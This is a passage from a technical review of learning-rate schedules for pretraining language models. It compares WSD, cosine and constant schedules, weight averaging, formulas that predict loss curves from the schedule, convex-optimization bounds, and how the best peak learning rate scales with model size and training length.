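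Shape made a larger difference in the other test, a small image classifier, where the best schedule families cut the training error from 9.2 to about 6.4 percent. The 0.02 nats is therefore a result for one small language model, not a general limit on how much a better shape can help.

The best shapes warmed up for 10 to 30 percent of the run and decayed for the rest. The best schedules found in the least constrained family also followed this pattern, although the search covered that family poorly. This supports the conditions attached to the 2020 claim. In the regression problem, however, the optimal schedule had no warmup and stayed nearly flat until a sharp decay at the end, so the best schedule for a simple mathematical model may not suit a neural network.

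Naganuma and colleagues used no weight decay in their main search for the best schedule shapes. When they added some, the best shapes kept the learning rate high for longer before lowering it. They then tested each winning shape at other strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay during the search | Perplexity with no weight decay | Perplexity with weight decay of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.75 | 29.2 |
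| 0.001 | 27.08 | 27.05 |

At a weight decay of 0.001, the shape found without weight decay is about 0.08 nats worse than the shape found for that setting, about four times the gap between the cosine and the best families. If each shape kept its original peak learning rate, part of the difference may come from the peak. Weight decay of 0.01 or more ruined training for every shape, with perplexities of 69 and above. Bergsma and colleagues and the LLM-jp-4 team trained normally at 0.1, so their software probably defines the weight decay value differently.

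Momentum also affected the best shape in one case, but Adam's β₂ setting had no convincing effect. A gentler decay worked better in longer runs, with warmup taking about the same fraction of the run. Copying a schedule shape from a project with different settings may therefore hurt performance more than the differences between common shapes would suggest.

### Averaging in place of decay

WSD still needs a decay for every finished model, but averaging saved copies of the parameters can avoid this. At a high constant learning rate, the parameters keep moving around a low-loss region, and the average of many positions is closer to the center of that region than a typical single position is.

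Hägele and colleagues averaged the weights of their 210-million-parameter model over windows of up to 2,500 steps. At a constant learning rate, this lowered the loss considerably without extra training, but it didn't match learning-rate decay. They also tested a schedule-free optimizer, which builds averaging into every update and needs no planned decay. Its results depended heavily on its momentum settings, and with one pair of values the loss rose toward the end of the run. The optimizer did very well with a better pair, but WSD still matched or beat it.

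A later comparison, in *SOLAR* (2026), was more favorable. Shang, Wang and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, using tuned schedules and both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer. The table shows perplexity on held-out text from a single seed.

| Optimizer and schedule | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cosine | 30.49 | 24.52 | 18.31 | 16.52 |
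| AdamW, WSD | 29.80 | 23.96 | 18.75 | 16.29 |
| AdamW, schedule-free | 30.28 | 24.49 | 18.14 | 16.45 |
| Muon, cosine | 29.20 | 22.55 | 16.87 | 14.36 |
| Muon, WSD | 29.18 | 22.47 | 16.62 | 14.31 |

The schedule-free optimizer beat the cosine schedule at every size, but by less than 0.01 nats. WSD and cosine differed by at most 0.024 nats, and with AdamW their order reversed at 350 million parameters. With one seed, differences this small could be noise. Switching from AdamW to Muon at 1 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.13 nats, several times the largest difference between these schedules.

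SOLAR is a small neural network that adjusts the learning rate during training, separately for each group of parameters. With AdamW at 1 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 14.83, compared with 16.52 for the cosine, a difference of 0.11 nats in loss. This doesn't show that a much better schedule shape exists, because when Shang and colleagues applied SOLAR's average rate at each step to the whole model as an ordinary schedule, the perplexity was 20.06, far worse than the cosine's. Only part of the improvement came from giving different parts of the model different rates. In tests at 130 million parameters, a version of SOLAR that adjusted a single rate for the whole model averaged a perplexity of 23.74 over two seeds, compared with 24.52 for the cosine and 23.96 for WSD in the table. Separate rates lowered the average to 22.87. The 2020 experiment didn't test either kind of adjustment.

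Averaging can also supplement decay. Grigorev averaged the last ten saved copies of a 430-million-parameter model, giving more weight to recent ones, and the model's mean score on five tests rose from 0.560 to 0.574. The learning rate in the last stage of training had fallen only to a third of its peak, so the averaging may have provided some of the benefit of a fuller decay.

### How much decay lowers the loss

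The gain from decay depends on the schedule it is compared with. In Bergsma and colleagues' table, the best constant run ended at a loss of 2.711 nats and the best linear decay to zero at 2.571, a reduction of 5.2 percent. The best constant run used a peak learning rate one eighth as high, because a constant schedule has no later stage to remove the noise from a higher rate. Decay to zero lowered the loss by just 0.8 percent compared with decay to a tenth of the peak. Grigorev's 20 percent decay lowered the loss by 2.0 percent compared with a run that stayed at the same constant rate.

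Studies disagree about whether the gain from learning-rate decay grows with scale. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports a constant gain of 2.45 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval of about ±0.14 percentage points. The direct measurements come from models with 25 million and 85 million parameters, trained with and without decay over the last 20 percent of steps, with the learning rate retuned for each batch size. The results for larger models are weaker evidence because they are partly extrapolated.

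Even a constant percentage reduction in loss can become more valuable with scale. If the loss follows a pure power law with the exponents in that study, a 2.45 percent reduction has the same effect as 61 to 65 percent more compute at any size. But if scaling can never push the loss below, say, 1.7 nats, matching that reduction takes a larger increase in compute as the loss falls. At a loss of 3 nats, the reduction is 0.074 nats, or about 6 percent of what scaling could still remove. At 2 nats, it is 0.049 nats, or about 16 percent.

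In other experiments, the percentage itself grew. Porian and colleagues' loss curves showed that decay helped more at larger compute budgets. Bergsma and colleagues found that the advantage of decaying to zero over decaying to a tenth grew with tokens per parameter. Their scaling laws, fitted to models of up to 2.75 billion parameters, showed it growing with model size too. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* also reported larger gains from decay in larger models.

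Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. The diffusion researchers increased the batch size almost in proportion to the training text when they chose the best settings for larger budgets, while Porian and colleagues used the same batch size at every budget in their runs with decay. Larger batches have less gradient noise, so decay has less to remove. But the diffusion researchers also started decays at several points along a single run with a fixed batch size, and the gain still looked constant.

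For ordinary language models, the evidence that the gain from decay grows with scale is stronger than the evidence that it stays constant, because the first comes from several groups and the second from a different type of model. A single percentage taken from small models could therefore predict too high a loss for a large one, so forecasters who skip the decay to save compute should measure its effect at several scales before correcting for it.

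## 2024 to 2026: formulas that predict the loss from the whole schedule

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 hold only for runs with the same kind of schedule. From 2024 on, several groups developed formulas that take the learning rate at every step as input. A researcher can fit such a formula to a few short runs, then calculate how much a different schedule would change the loss. These calculations could replace some of the measurements described above.

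### Summed learning rate and credit for decay

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, started from runs at a constant learning rate. Any step of such a run could be the last step of a shorter one, so the whole loss curve follows the usual power law, L₀ + A/s^α at step s. When the learning rate falls, the loss drops below that curve, and the drop has much the same shape as the fall in the learning rate. So they subtracted from the power law a term that depends on how far the rate has fallen.

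They also made two corrections. A step at a low learning rate moves the parameters less, so they replaced the number of steps with the sum of the learning rates. They then found that the loss lags behind the schedule. In test runs where the rate fell over 100 to 2,000 steps and then rose again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned upward. The credit for each fall therefore has to build up gradually. The resulting law is

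L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the summed learning rate. S₂ is the credit for decay, which adds up the contributions of all the falls in the rate. A fall of size Δ with n steps left in the run contributes

Δ × (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.999, the value Tissue and colleagues used, each drop in the learning rate adds 63 percent of its full contribution to S₂ after 1,000 steps and 95 percent after 3,000. An increase in the rate subtracts from S₂ in the same gradual way. The other four constants are fitted. In the river-valley picture, S₁ measures how far the model has moved downstream, and S₂ measures how far it has settled toward the river.

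The cause of the lag is unknown. Tissue and colleagues suspected Adam's running averages, but the loss curves hardly changed when they varied β₂.

### Four schedules compared

Tissue and colleagues fitted L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411 for a model with 594 million non-embedding parameters. The table uses these constants for runs of 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, ignoring warmup. The WSD schedule decays linearly over the last 20 percent of steps. The losses are only illustrative, because the constants come from runs with a peak of 0.0002.

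| Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | A · S₁^(−α) | C · S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.0 | 0 | 0.234 | 0 | 2.862 |
| Linear | 1.5 | 0.270 | 0.343 | 0.111 | 2.860 |
| Cosine | 1.5 | 0.287 | 0.343 | 0.118 | 2.853 |
| WSD | 2.7 | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.070 | 2.806 |

Cosine and linear decay have similar predicted losses because they have the same sum and almost the same credit for decay. The cosine gets slightly more credit because less of its fall comes in the last thousand steps. The constant schedule has twice their sum, which lowers its predicted loss by 0.109 nats relative to theirs, but it gets no credit for decay, which lowers theirs by 0.111 to 0.118 nats. WSD keeps most of the constant schedule's sum and still gets more than half of the available credit.

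The constant schedule loses narrowly here, and it can win in a shorter run or at a lower peak. With a peak of 0.0002, the formula predicts that its loss after 10,000 steps will be 0.057 nats lower than the cosine's. Tissue and colleagues sometimes saw this reversal in their own runs. In a run ten times longer, the constant schedule's larger sum of learning rates reduces the predicted loss by much less, while decay reduces it by about the same amount as before. At 100,000 steps and a peak of 0.0003, the constant schedule is 0.093 nats worse than the cosine. Cosine and linear are only 0.001 nats apart, and WSD's lead over the cosine has shrunk from 0.047 to 0.021.

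### What this says about the 2020 condition

Kaplan and colleagues' claim requires a large enough summed learning rate, but they didn't say how large. The S₁ term has no threshold and shrinks more and more slowly as S₁ grows. Halving S₁ multiplies the term by 2^0.55, or 1.46. With the constants above, halving a sum larger than about 12 adds less than 0.05 nats to the loss, which was the noise level in the 2020 experiment. The default 2020 run, with a 3-million-parameter model, had a sum of about 145, so halving it would have added only 0.013 nats. These constants come from a model about 200 times larger, so 12 is a rough guide at best.

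The S₂ term, which lowers the predicted loss, helps explain the condition on the final decay. For any schedule that falls from a given peak to zero, S₂ is at most 1,000 times the peak. Over 250,000 steps, cosine and linear decay both reach more than 99 percent of that maximum. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' observation that the final decay gives a roughly fixed improvement. The shape of the decay matters more in short runs, where a larger part of the fall comes too late to have its full effect on S₂.

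The law doesn't explain the warmup condition. Tissue and colleagues calculated S₁ and S₂ as if the rate had been at its peak throughout the warmup. In a separate test, they found that 500 warmup steps gave a lower loss than 100 or none.

### Accuracy and failures of the first law

Tissue and colleagues fitted their law to two 20,000-step runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with cosine decay. They then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules, including one whose rate rose and fell repeatedly. The average error was about 0.2 percent, or roughly 0.005 nats. That is accurate enough to estimate how much skipping decay raises the loss in a long run, but not to choose between linear and cosine decay. The law predicts a slightly lower loss with cosine decay, whereas Bergsma and colleagues measured a loss 0.003 nats lower with linear decay.

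The law also correctly predicted that a cosine-shaped decay would beat the 1 − √x curve when the decay is long. Hägele and colleagues had reported that 1 − √x does better whatever share of the run the decay takes up. In 50,000-step runs, 1 − √x did better when the decay took 10 percent of the steps, and the cosine shape did better when it took 50 percent.

Researchers can't use the law to choose the peak learning rate, which is a serious limitation. Raising the peak increases both S₁ and S₂, so the predicted loss keeps falling, even at rates where a real run would diverge. Tissue and colleagues state the law only for a fixed peak. The table above compares every schedule at the same peak, which may exaggerate WSD's advantage.

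The law also predicts that the loss can fall while the parameters stay fixed. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and zero for the last 2,000. The parameters stop changing at step 8,000, when the predicted loss is 2.893 nats. By step 10,000, the predicted loss has fallen to 2.786, lower than any in the table. Tissue and colleagues recognized this problem and tried a revised formula that predicts less improvement at low rates, but it fitted their data about as well as the original, so they kept the original.

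Their data also suggested that larger models gain more from decay, so in a version for several model sizes they multiplied the credit by a power of the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which uses the same S₂ with λ = 0.996, found that the benefit of decay grew with model size for ordinary text but not for image captions.

### The multi-power law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, changed how the credit builds up. They first compared each run with a constant-rate run that had the same summed learning rate. The losses were similar, but the run with decay did better by an amount worth modeling. To measure it, they trained models at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, then cut the rate abruptly. The benefit grew quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A power law fitted this better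 than the exponential approach in Tissue and colleagues' law. Their formula is

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − B · Σₖ Δₖ · [1 − (1 + C · Sₖ / ηₖ^γ)^(−β)]

Here Δₖ is the drop in the learning rate at step k, ηₖ is the new rate, and Sₖ is the sum of the learning rates from step k onward. Each drop lowers the predicted loss by an amount proportional to its size, and this reduction now grows with Sₖ instead of with the number of steps.

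The formula has seven constants. Luo and colleagues fitted them for each model size using three runs: a 24,000-step run with a constant learning rate, a 24,000-step run with a cosine schedule, and a 16,000-step run with one abrupt cut in the learning rate. They then predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules, including WSD, and of constant and cosine runs three times as long. The table shows the average absolute error in nats.

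| Model size | Tissue and colleagues' law | Multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Both errors are small, though larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats for the smallest model. The multi-power law became less accurate at higher peak learning rates. Like the earlier law, it treats the peak rate as fixed.

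*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a less favorable estimate of how well such predictions transfer between schedules. Its formula, which builds on Tissue and colleagues' law, predicted cosine runs with an average error of 0.2 to 0.5 percent when fitted to WSD runs. Errors rose to 0.4 to 0.8 percent when it was fitted to cosine runs and used to predict WSD. At a loss of 3 nats, 0.8 percent is 0.024 nats, about as large as many of the measured differences between schedules.

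Luo and colleagues also used their law to search for a better schedule. They treated the rate at every step as a separate variable and minimized the predicted final loss, allowing the rate to stay level or fall but never rise. The result looked like WSD, although they had fitted the law without any WSD runs. In a 24,000-step run of the 400-million-parameter model, the rate stayed at its peak for about three-quarters of the steps and then fell almost to zero. The decay roughly followed

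rate = peak × (1 − x)^1.5

where x is the fraction of the decay completed. The optimized schedules beat the cosine by more than 0.02 nats, and the average score on six language tests rose from 48.9 to 50.0. They also did better than WSD schedules with a tuned decay length. The same search with Tissue and colleagues' law gives what Luo and colleagues call a collapsed schedule, which they prove is not the best one. The zero-rate example above shows how a law that rewards idle steps can favor such a schedule.

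The advantage over the cosine may partly reflect the shared peak of 0.0003, which could have been too low for the cosine.

*Puro-2B* (2026), a report by other researchers on training a small model for under $5,090, adapts the law by applying it to an effective learning rate calculated for one group of the model's weights.

### A bound from convex optimization

The formulas so far describe the effect of decay without deriving it. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that existing theory for a much simpler problem reproduces many of the observed patterns. The theory covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. It gives an upper limit on how far the final loss can be above the minimum, for any schedule. With the best peak for each schedule, the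 limit has the form

F × D × G / √T

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, G is a limit on the size of the gradients, and T is the number of steps. Only F depends on the shape of the schedule. For a constant rate, F grows with the logarithm of the run length, from 3.3 at 10,000 steps to 3.9 at a million. For linear decay to zero, it stays at about 2. WSD also avoids the logarithmic growth, so in this theory a constant schedule falls further behind as runs get longer.

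Schaipp and colleagues plotted the limit step by step and found that it looked much like the loss curves of real language models, including the sudden drop when WSD starts to lower the learning rate. The drop was clear only when they assumed that the gradients don't shrink toward zero during training. The theory also predicts that the best peak learning rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for WSD, as Hägele and colleagues had measured.

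The theory helps explain why some researchers recommend decaying throughout the run and others recommend a short decay at the end. Linear decay over the whole run gives the lowest limit if the peak learning rate is fully tuned, but a shorter decay can be better if the peak is fixed at a lower value. Luo and colleagues fixed the peak and found a WSD-like schedule, while Bergsma and colleagues tuned it and found that linear decay to zero did slightly better than WSD.

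Schaipp and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model trained for 50,000 steps. The theory predicts that the best peak learning rate for linear decay is about twice that for a WSD schedule that decays over the last 20 percent of steps, and the measured ratio matched this almost exactly. With the best peak for each, linear decay ended at a loss of 2.9535 nats and WSD at 2.9660.

They also used the theory to extend WSD runs. The best learning rate is lower for a longer run, so they cut the rate for the added steps to 52.5 percent of its original value when doubling a run's length, and to 37.5 percent when quadrupling it. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 nats compared with keeping the original rate, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 6 to 7 percent more training.

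It is unclear why the theory matches the loss curves so closely, and Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation. The theory assumes a convex problem, which training a neural network isn't, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. It gives only an upper limit on the loss, which can be far from the actual value, so agreement in the shape of the curves doesn't show that the theory correctly explains them.

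*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) turns this approach into a scaling law. If the peak learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the training length, so does the part of the loss that more training can remove. This fixes the exponent for training length at 0.5, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.28 for training data. Over a wide range of run lengths, the two exponents give very different forecasts.

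### Functional scaling laws

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the whole loss curve in kernel regression, a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. Kernel regression fits a weighted sum of fixed features to noisy data, so training changes only the weights. The features range from important ones that the model learns quickly to minor ones that it learns slowly.

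They measure progress in intrinsic time, the summed learning rate. The loss above the unavoidable minimum has three parts: the error from the model's limited size, what the model hasn't yet learned, and the remaining effect of gradient noise. The second part shrinks as a power of intrinsic time. A higher learning rate adds more noise per unit of intrinsic time, but the effect of old noise fades, also as a power law. Decaying the learning rate helps because it reduces the noise added near the end, when little time is left for it to fade. This result supports Luo and colleagues' choice of a power law over an exponential, and the two formulas are nearly equivalent after some rearrangement.

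In this model, the schedule changes the exponent of the scaling law. Li and colleagues call the exponent for task difficulty s, where a smaller value means a harder task. With the best peak for each schedule, the removable loss on hard tasks falls with the amount of data D as

- D^(−s/(s + 1)) for a constant rate
- D^(−s) for WSD

For s = 0.5, a hundred times more data cuts the removable loss by a factor of 4.6 with a constant learning rate and 10 with WSD. A forecast fitted to constant-rate runs would therefore overestimate the loss of models trained with decay, and the error would grow with scale. Language models may not behave this way, since the benefit of decay grew with scale in some studies but not in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*.

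Li and colleagues also tested the formula on ordinary language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. They fitted it to runs that cut the rate at 80 and 90 percent of training, and it accurately predicted the loss curves for cosine and WSD. When they searched for the best schedule for another 1-billion-parameter model, they again found one similar to WSD, with a final rate far below a tenth of the peak. This schedule gave a lower loss than all three standard schedules.

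### Learning rate and batch size together

Larger batches also reduce gradient noise, so raising the batch size can partly replace learning-rate decay. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, September 2026) extended the functional scaling laws to schedules that change both settings. In its formula, intrinsic time and the ratio of batch size to learning rate determine the loss. Doubling the batch size doubles this ratio, and so does halving the learning rate. The run with the halved rate needs twice as many steps to reach the same intrinsic time, but both runs use the same amount of data and should reach the same loss.

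They tested this on language models with 124 million and 300 million parameters. With plain gradient descent, runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate had nearly identical loss curves when plotted against intrinsic time, even if the two settings themselves differed. With Muon, the newer optimizer, the curves matched when the batch size divided by the square of the learning rate was the same, so the rule for trading one setting against the other depends on the optimizer.

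Wang and colleagues also worked out when a schedule changes the scaling law. Suppose that without label noise (random errors in the training answers) the removable loss would fall as T^(−0.5), where T is intrinsic time, and that the effect of old noise fades quickly. If the ratio of batch size to learning rate grows as T^0.8, the noise's contribution to the loss shrinks faster than the rest, and the exponent stays at 0.5. If the ratio grows only as T^0.3, the noise eventually dominates and the exponent drops to 0.3. If the ratio never grows, as with a constant learning rate and batch size, the noise's contribution never shrinks to zero and the loss levels off above its minimum.

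It is harder to say which of these cases applies to language models, because the fitted exponent for how noise fades was between 0.95 and 1.02 on three text collections. The theory has separate rules for exponents above and below 1, and excludes 1 itself because the pure power laws break down there.

### Opt-Laws

*Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) predicts only the final loss, but its formula, Opt-Laws, allows the peak learning rate and the warmup to vary. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the loss falls as the sum of the learning rates over the warmup and the sum over the rest of the run increase. The loss rises if the learning rate changes too abruptly, because the model may then settle in a poor region.

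Xie and colleagues use this formula to argue that Kaplan and colleagues' small model was too close to convergence for the schedule to matter. In a longer run with the same proportions, the sums grow and the rate changes more gradually. All the terms that depend on the schedule shrink toward zero, so the predicted difference between cosine and WSD disappears. For a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), the fitted formula predicted that the choice of warmup and peak would matter less as training grew from 3 to 30 billion tokens.

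Tissue and colleagues' law also predicts that cosine and WSD converge, but the two formulas disagree about schedules without decay. Tissue and colleagues' law predicts that a constant schedule remains worse however long the run. The simple version of Opt-Laws, which Xie and colleagues designed for schedules that end at zero, would predict the lowest loss of all for a constant schedule, because the sum is as large as possible and the rate never changes after warmup. This version therefore can't explain why the 2020 claim needs a final decay.

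Xie and colleagues compared a fuller version, which has 16 fitted coefficients, to Tissue and colleagues' law on a grid of model sizes, data sizes, peak learning rates and warmups. All the runs used linear decay.

| Method | Average error | Near-optimal setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss for that model and data size | 1.08% | 3% |
| Tissue and colleagues' law | 1.81% | 74% |
| Opt-Laws | 0.50% | 94% |

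Tissue and colleagues' law had a larger average error than guessing the average loss every time, but it was far better at choosing settings. The comparison puts their law at a disadvantage because the peak learning rate varied, and they had stated the law only for a fixed peak. The comparison also doesn't show which formula better predicts the effect of schedule shape, because the shape never changed.

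### The largest tests

None of these papers uses its formula to forecast a run at the scale of today's leading models. The largest model they cover is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Tissue and colleagues fitted their law closely to BLOOM's published loss curve, but fitting a finished run doesn't show that the law could have predicted that run or would predict the loss under another schedule. The same applies to Luo and colleagues' fit to the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo.

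The actual predictions are for smaller models. Tissue and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a run ten times longer than those they used for fitting. Luo and colleagues made predictions for models with up to 1 billion parameters and runs of up to 144 billion tokens. Xie and colleagues tested Opt-Laws on mixture-of-experts models with up to 4 billion parameters and over 450 billion tokens. A developer planning a much larger run would have to assume that the fitted constants, and the way they change with model size, hold far beyond these tests.

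## 2022 to 2026: the learning-rate value in pretraining, and whether larger models are less sensitive to it

To compare pretraining fairly with fine-tuning, we need to know how much the peak learning rate matters in pretraining, as well as the shape of the schedule. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the peak for larger models, and Naganuma and colleagues found that the peak mattered far more than the choice among ordinary schedule families. It is less clear how precisely engineers have to set the peak, and whether larger models are less sensitive to it.

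### A random search at seven sizes

Lourie and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, doubling from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with randomly drawn values for seven hyperparameters. The peak learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, the batch size from 64 to 4,096 sequences, and the warmup from a thousandth to an eighth of the run. The other four were weight decay, Adam's two averaging settings, and a setting for how the model encodes token positions. They tried over 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest.

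The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. A 73 percent chance of finding at least one such combination takes sixteen random tries at the smaller size and four at the larger.

This is a loose standard for a good result. If a token averages four or five characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, six times the noise in the 2020 schedule experiment. The percentages therefore don't show that larger models are less sensitive to the small differences between reasonable schedules. They also cover seven settings together, so they don't isolate the learning rate's effect.

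The change depended on both model size and the amount of training data. Lourie and colleagues compared the best run with the run at the 25th percentile. The gap between them nearly closed when the parameter count and the training data were both large, but increasing one while the other stayed small narrowed it only slightly.

### Why the scaling law appears only among tuned runs

The small models that forecasters rely on are also the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size. Sixteen were still too few for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was visible but gave poor forecasts, and with 256 it was accurate. Poor settings add a different amount of loss at each size, which can hide the steady improvement from scale.

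The number of runs needed depends on what Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent combinations of hyperparameters that account for most of the variation in loss near the optimum. They estimate that it falls from about two in small models to one in larger ones. The expected gap between the best run and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/M with two effective hyperparameters and 1/M² with one, where M is the number of runs near the optimum. By their calculation, which ignores random noise, about 14 runs with one effective hyperparameter do as well as 100 with two or 860 with three.

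Errors in the losses of the smallest and largest models distort a forecast most. Suppose a researcher fits a power law to four sizes, each a fixed multiple of the last, and predicts the loss one step further. If poor tuning raises the smallest model's loss by 2 percent, the forecast is about 1 percent too low. The same error in the largest model makes the forecast about 2 percent too high, and an error in the second-smallest has almost no effect. Undertuned small models made some of Ivgi and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts too optimistic in this way.

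Lourie and colleagues then refined a law based on their full search. Choosing the best settings separately for each model size and training length halved the squared error at 268 million parameters, compared with following the best run at each size. Decaying the learning rate gave the 98 percent cut mentioned earlier, which made the typical error about seven times smaller. They still consider tuning more important, because they could recognize the law without decay but not with too few runs. The benefit from decay is compatible with Porian and colleagues' finding that decay hardly affects the best model size, because Lourie and colleagues were forecasting the loss.

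A large search is feasible at these sizes. If training data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. But even careful tuning doesn't make extrapolation far beyond the data reliable. Scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data but diverged far from it, because their estimates of the loss that scaling can't remove varied widely.

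### Whether sensitivity really fades

In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate. This was true even with QK-layernorm, which greatly widened the range of learning rates at which models could train. QK-layernorm rescales the vectors a Transformer compares to calculate how much attention to give each token.

Both findings can be true because the two groups measured sensitivity differently. Very bad runs can dominate Wortsman and colleagues' average but don't affect Lourie and colleagues' count of near-best runs. The best peak learning rate also usually falls as models grow, so the top of Wortsman and colleagues' fixed range gets further from the best value. If the best peak drops from 0.01 to 0.001, their highest peak, 0.3, goes from 30 times the best value to 300 times. A larger model could therefore have a wider range of good learning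 rates and still do worse outside that range.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) supports the idea that larger models have a wider range of good learning rates. In networks with QK-layernorm, the range of near-optimal rates grew with network width.

Model design also matters. Lourie and colleagues repeated part of their search with post-normalization, an older design that normalizes a layer's output after adding it to the layer's input. Good settings became only slightly more common with scale, and many runs still clustered around a worse loss.

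Sensitivity may also appear to fade partly because it is measured in absolute terms. The group tried to predict the loss of every run near the optimum with a formula in which poor settings raise the removable loss by some percentage. A version that kept the same optimum and the same percentage penalties at every size worked surprisingly well. Letting the best settings change with scale reduced its squared error at 268 million parameters from 0.0100 to 0.0066, but letting the penalties change raised it to 0.0108.

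This suggests that poor settings may raise the removable loss by a similar percentage at every model size, and that the absolute increase shrinks with size mostly because larger models have less removable loss left. If so, a given mistake would waste a similar share of the compute in a small run and a large one. The evidence is tentative, since none of the formulas fitted well and their ranking depended on details of the fitting.

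### Longer runs need a lower peak

Engineers can't simply reuse a small model's learning rate for a large one, even if large models are less sensitive to it. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) measured how the best peak learning rate changes with training length, using more than 250 runs with cosine schedules. For each model size and training length, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the peak learning rate and took its lowest point as the best value.

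For a 50-million-parameter model, the best peak was 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens, 0.00098 at 50 billion and 0.00061 at 100 billion. Training four times longer therefore divided the best peak by 2.5, which means it fell roughly as the number of tokens to the power −0.67. Extending the pattern to 400 billion tokens gives

0.00061 / 2.5 ≈ 0.00024

and the measured best was 0.00021. At 800 billion tokens, a similar forecast was off by about 14 percent, whereas the best peak for 100 billion tokens was more than 3.5 times too high.

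The best peak fell more slowly in larger models. For those with at least 760 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues fitted

best peak = 0.00155 × N^(−0.23) × D^(−0.32)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, both in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the best peak by 0.59, and a tenfold increase in tokens multiplies it by 0.48. The formula also predicted the best peaks well for a 7-billion-parameter model that they hadn't used in the fit. Doubling the batch size of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised the best peak but hardly changed how it depended on training length.

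Using runs of up to 100 billion tokens, the group estimated the best peak learning rate for training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, an open model from Meta, on a trillion tokens. The estimate was 0.000115. Meta had used 0.0003, about 2.6 times as high. The estimate depends on a tenfold extrapolation in training length, which the group couldn't afford to test directly.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a similar pattern for the constant phase of WSD. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion total parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, then extrapolated the losses to 500 billion. Their exponents were −0.22 for model size and −0.35 for data, close to Bjorck and colleagues' values despite the different schedule and type of model. They fitted their formula to losses before any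 decay, so it may recommend too low a rate for a finished model, a risk that also appeared in the OpenEuroLLM experiments.

The best peak learning rate depends on weight decay, because the two together determine how far back AdamW's average of past updates reaches. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the best reach, as a share of the run, follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. An engineer may therefore be able to correct for a longer run partly by changing the weight decay instead of the peak learning rate.

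### Transferring settings from small models

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, lets engineers reuse a small model's learning rate in a wider one. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so changing every parameter by the same amount moves the unit's output further. To compensate, muP adjusts the parameters' starting values and, as *Dobb* (2026) describes, makes Adam's learning rate for hidden layers inversely proportional to their number of inputs. If 0.004 works best at a width of 512, the engineer can keep 0.004 as the nominal rate at a width of 4,096, and the hidden layers will train at 0.0005. Filatov, Ebert and colleagues point out in *Time Transfer* (2024) that this handles width but doesn't settle how the rate should change with training length. Bjorck and colleagues confirmed this with a 50-million-parameter muP model, whose best peak learning rate still fell as training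 grew from 25 to 100 billion tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tried to close such gaps by adding rules for depth, weight decay and training length to muP. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either this extended muP or a single learning rate from their fitted formula. The fitted rate gave better test scores at both sizes. After a final decay on another 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2 percent with muP. On a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.8 percent with the fitted rate and 40.6 percent with muP.

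Newer model designs may have reduced the need for muP. Supporters of muP argue that without it, some internal values grow out of control as models get wider. Zhou and colleagues saw this growth in the attention scores only when they left out QK normalization. They also tuned separate learning rates for four parts of the model, but this barely changed the loss compared with using a single rate.

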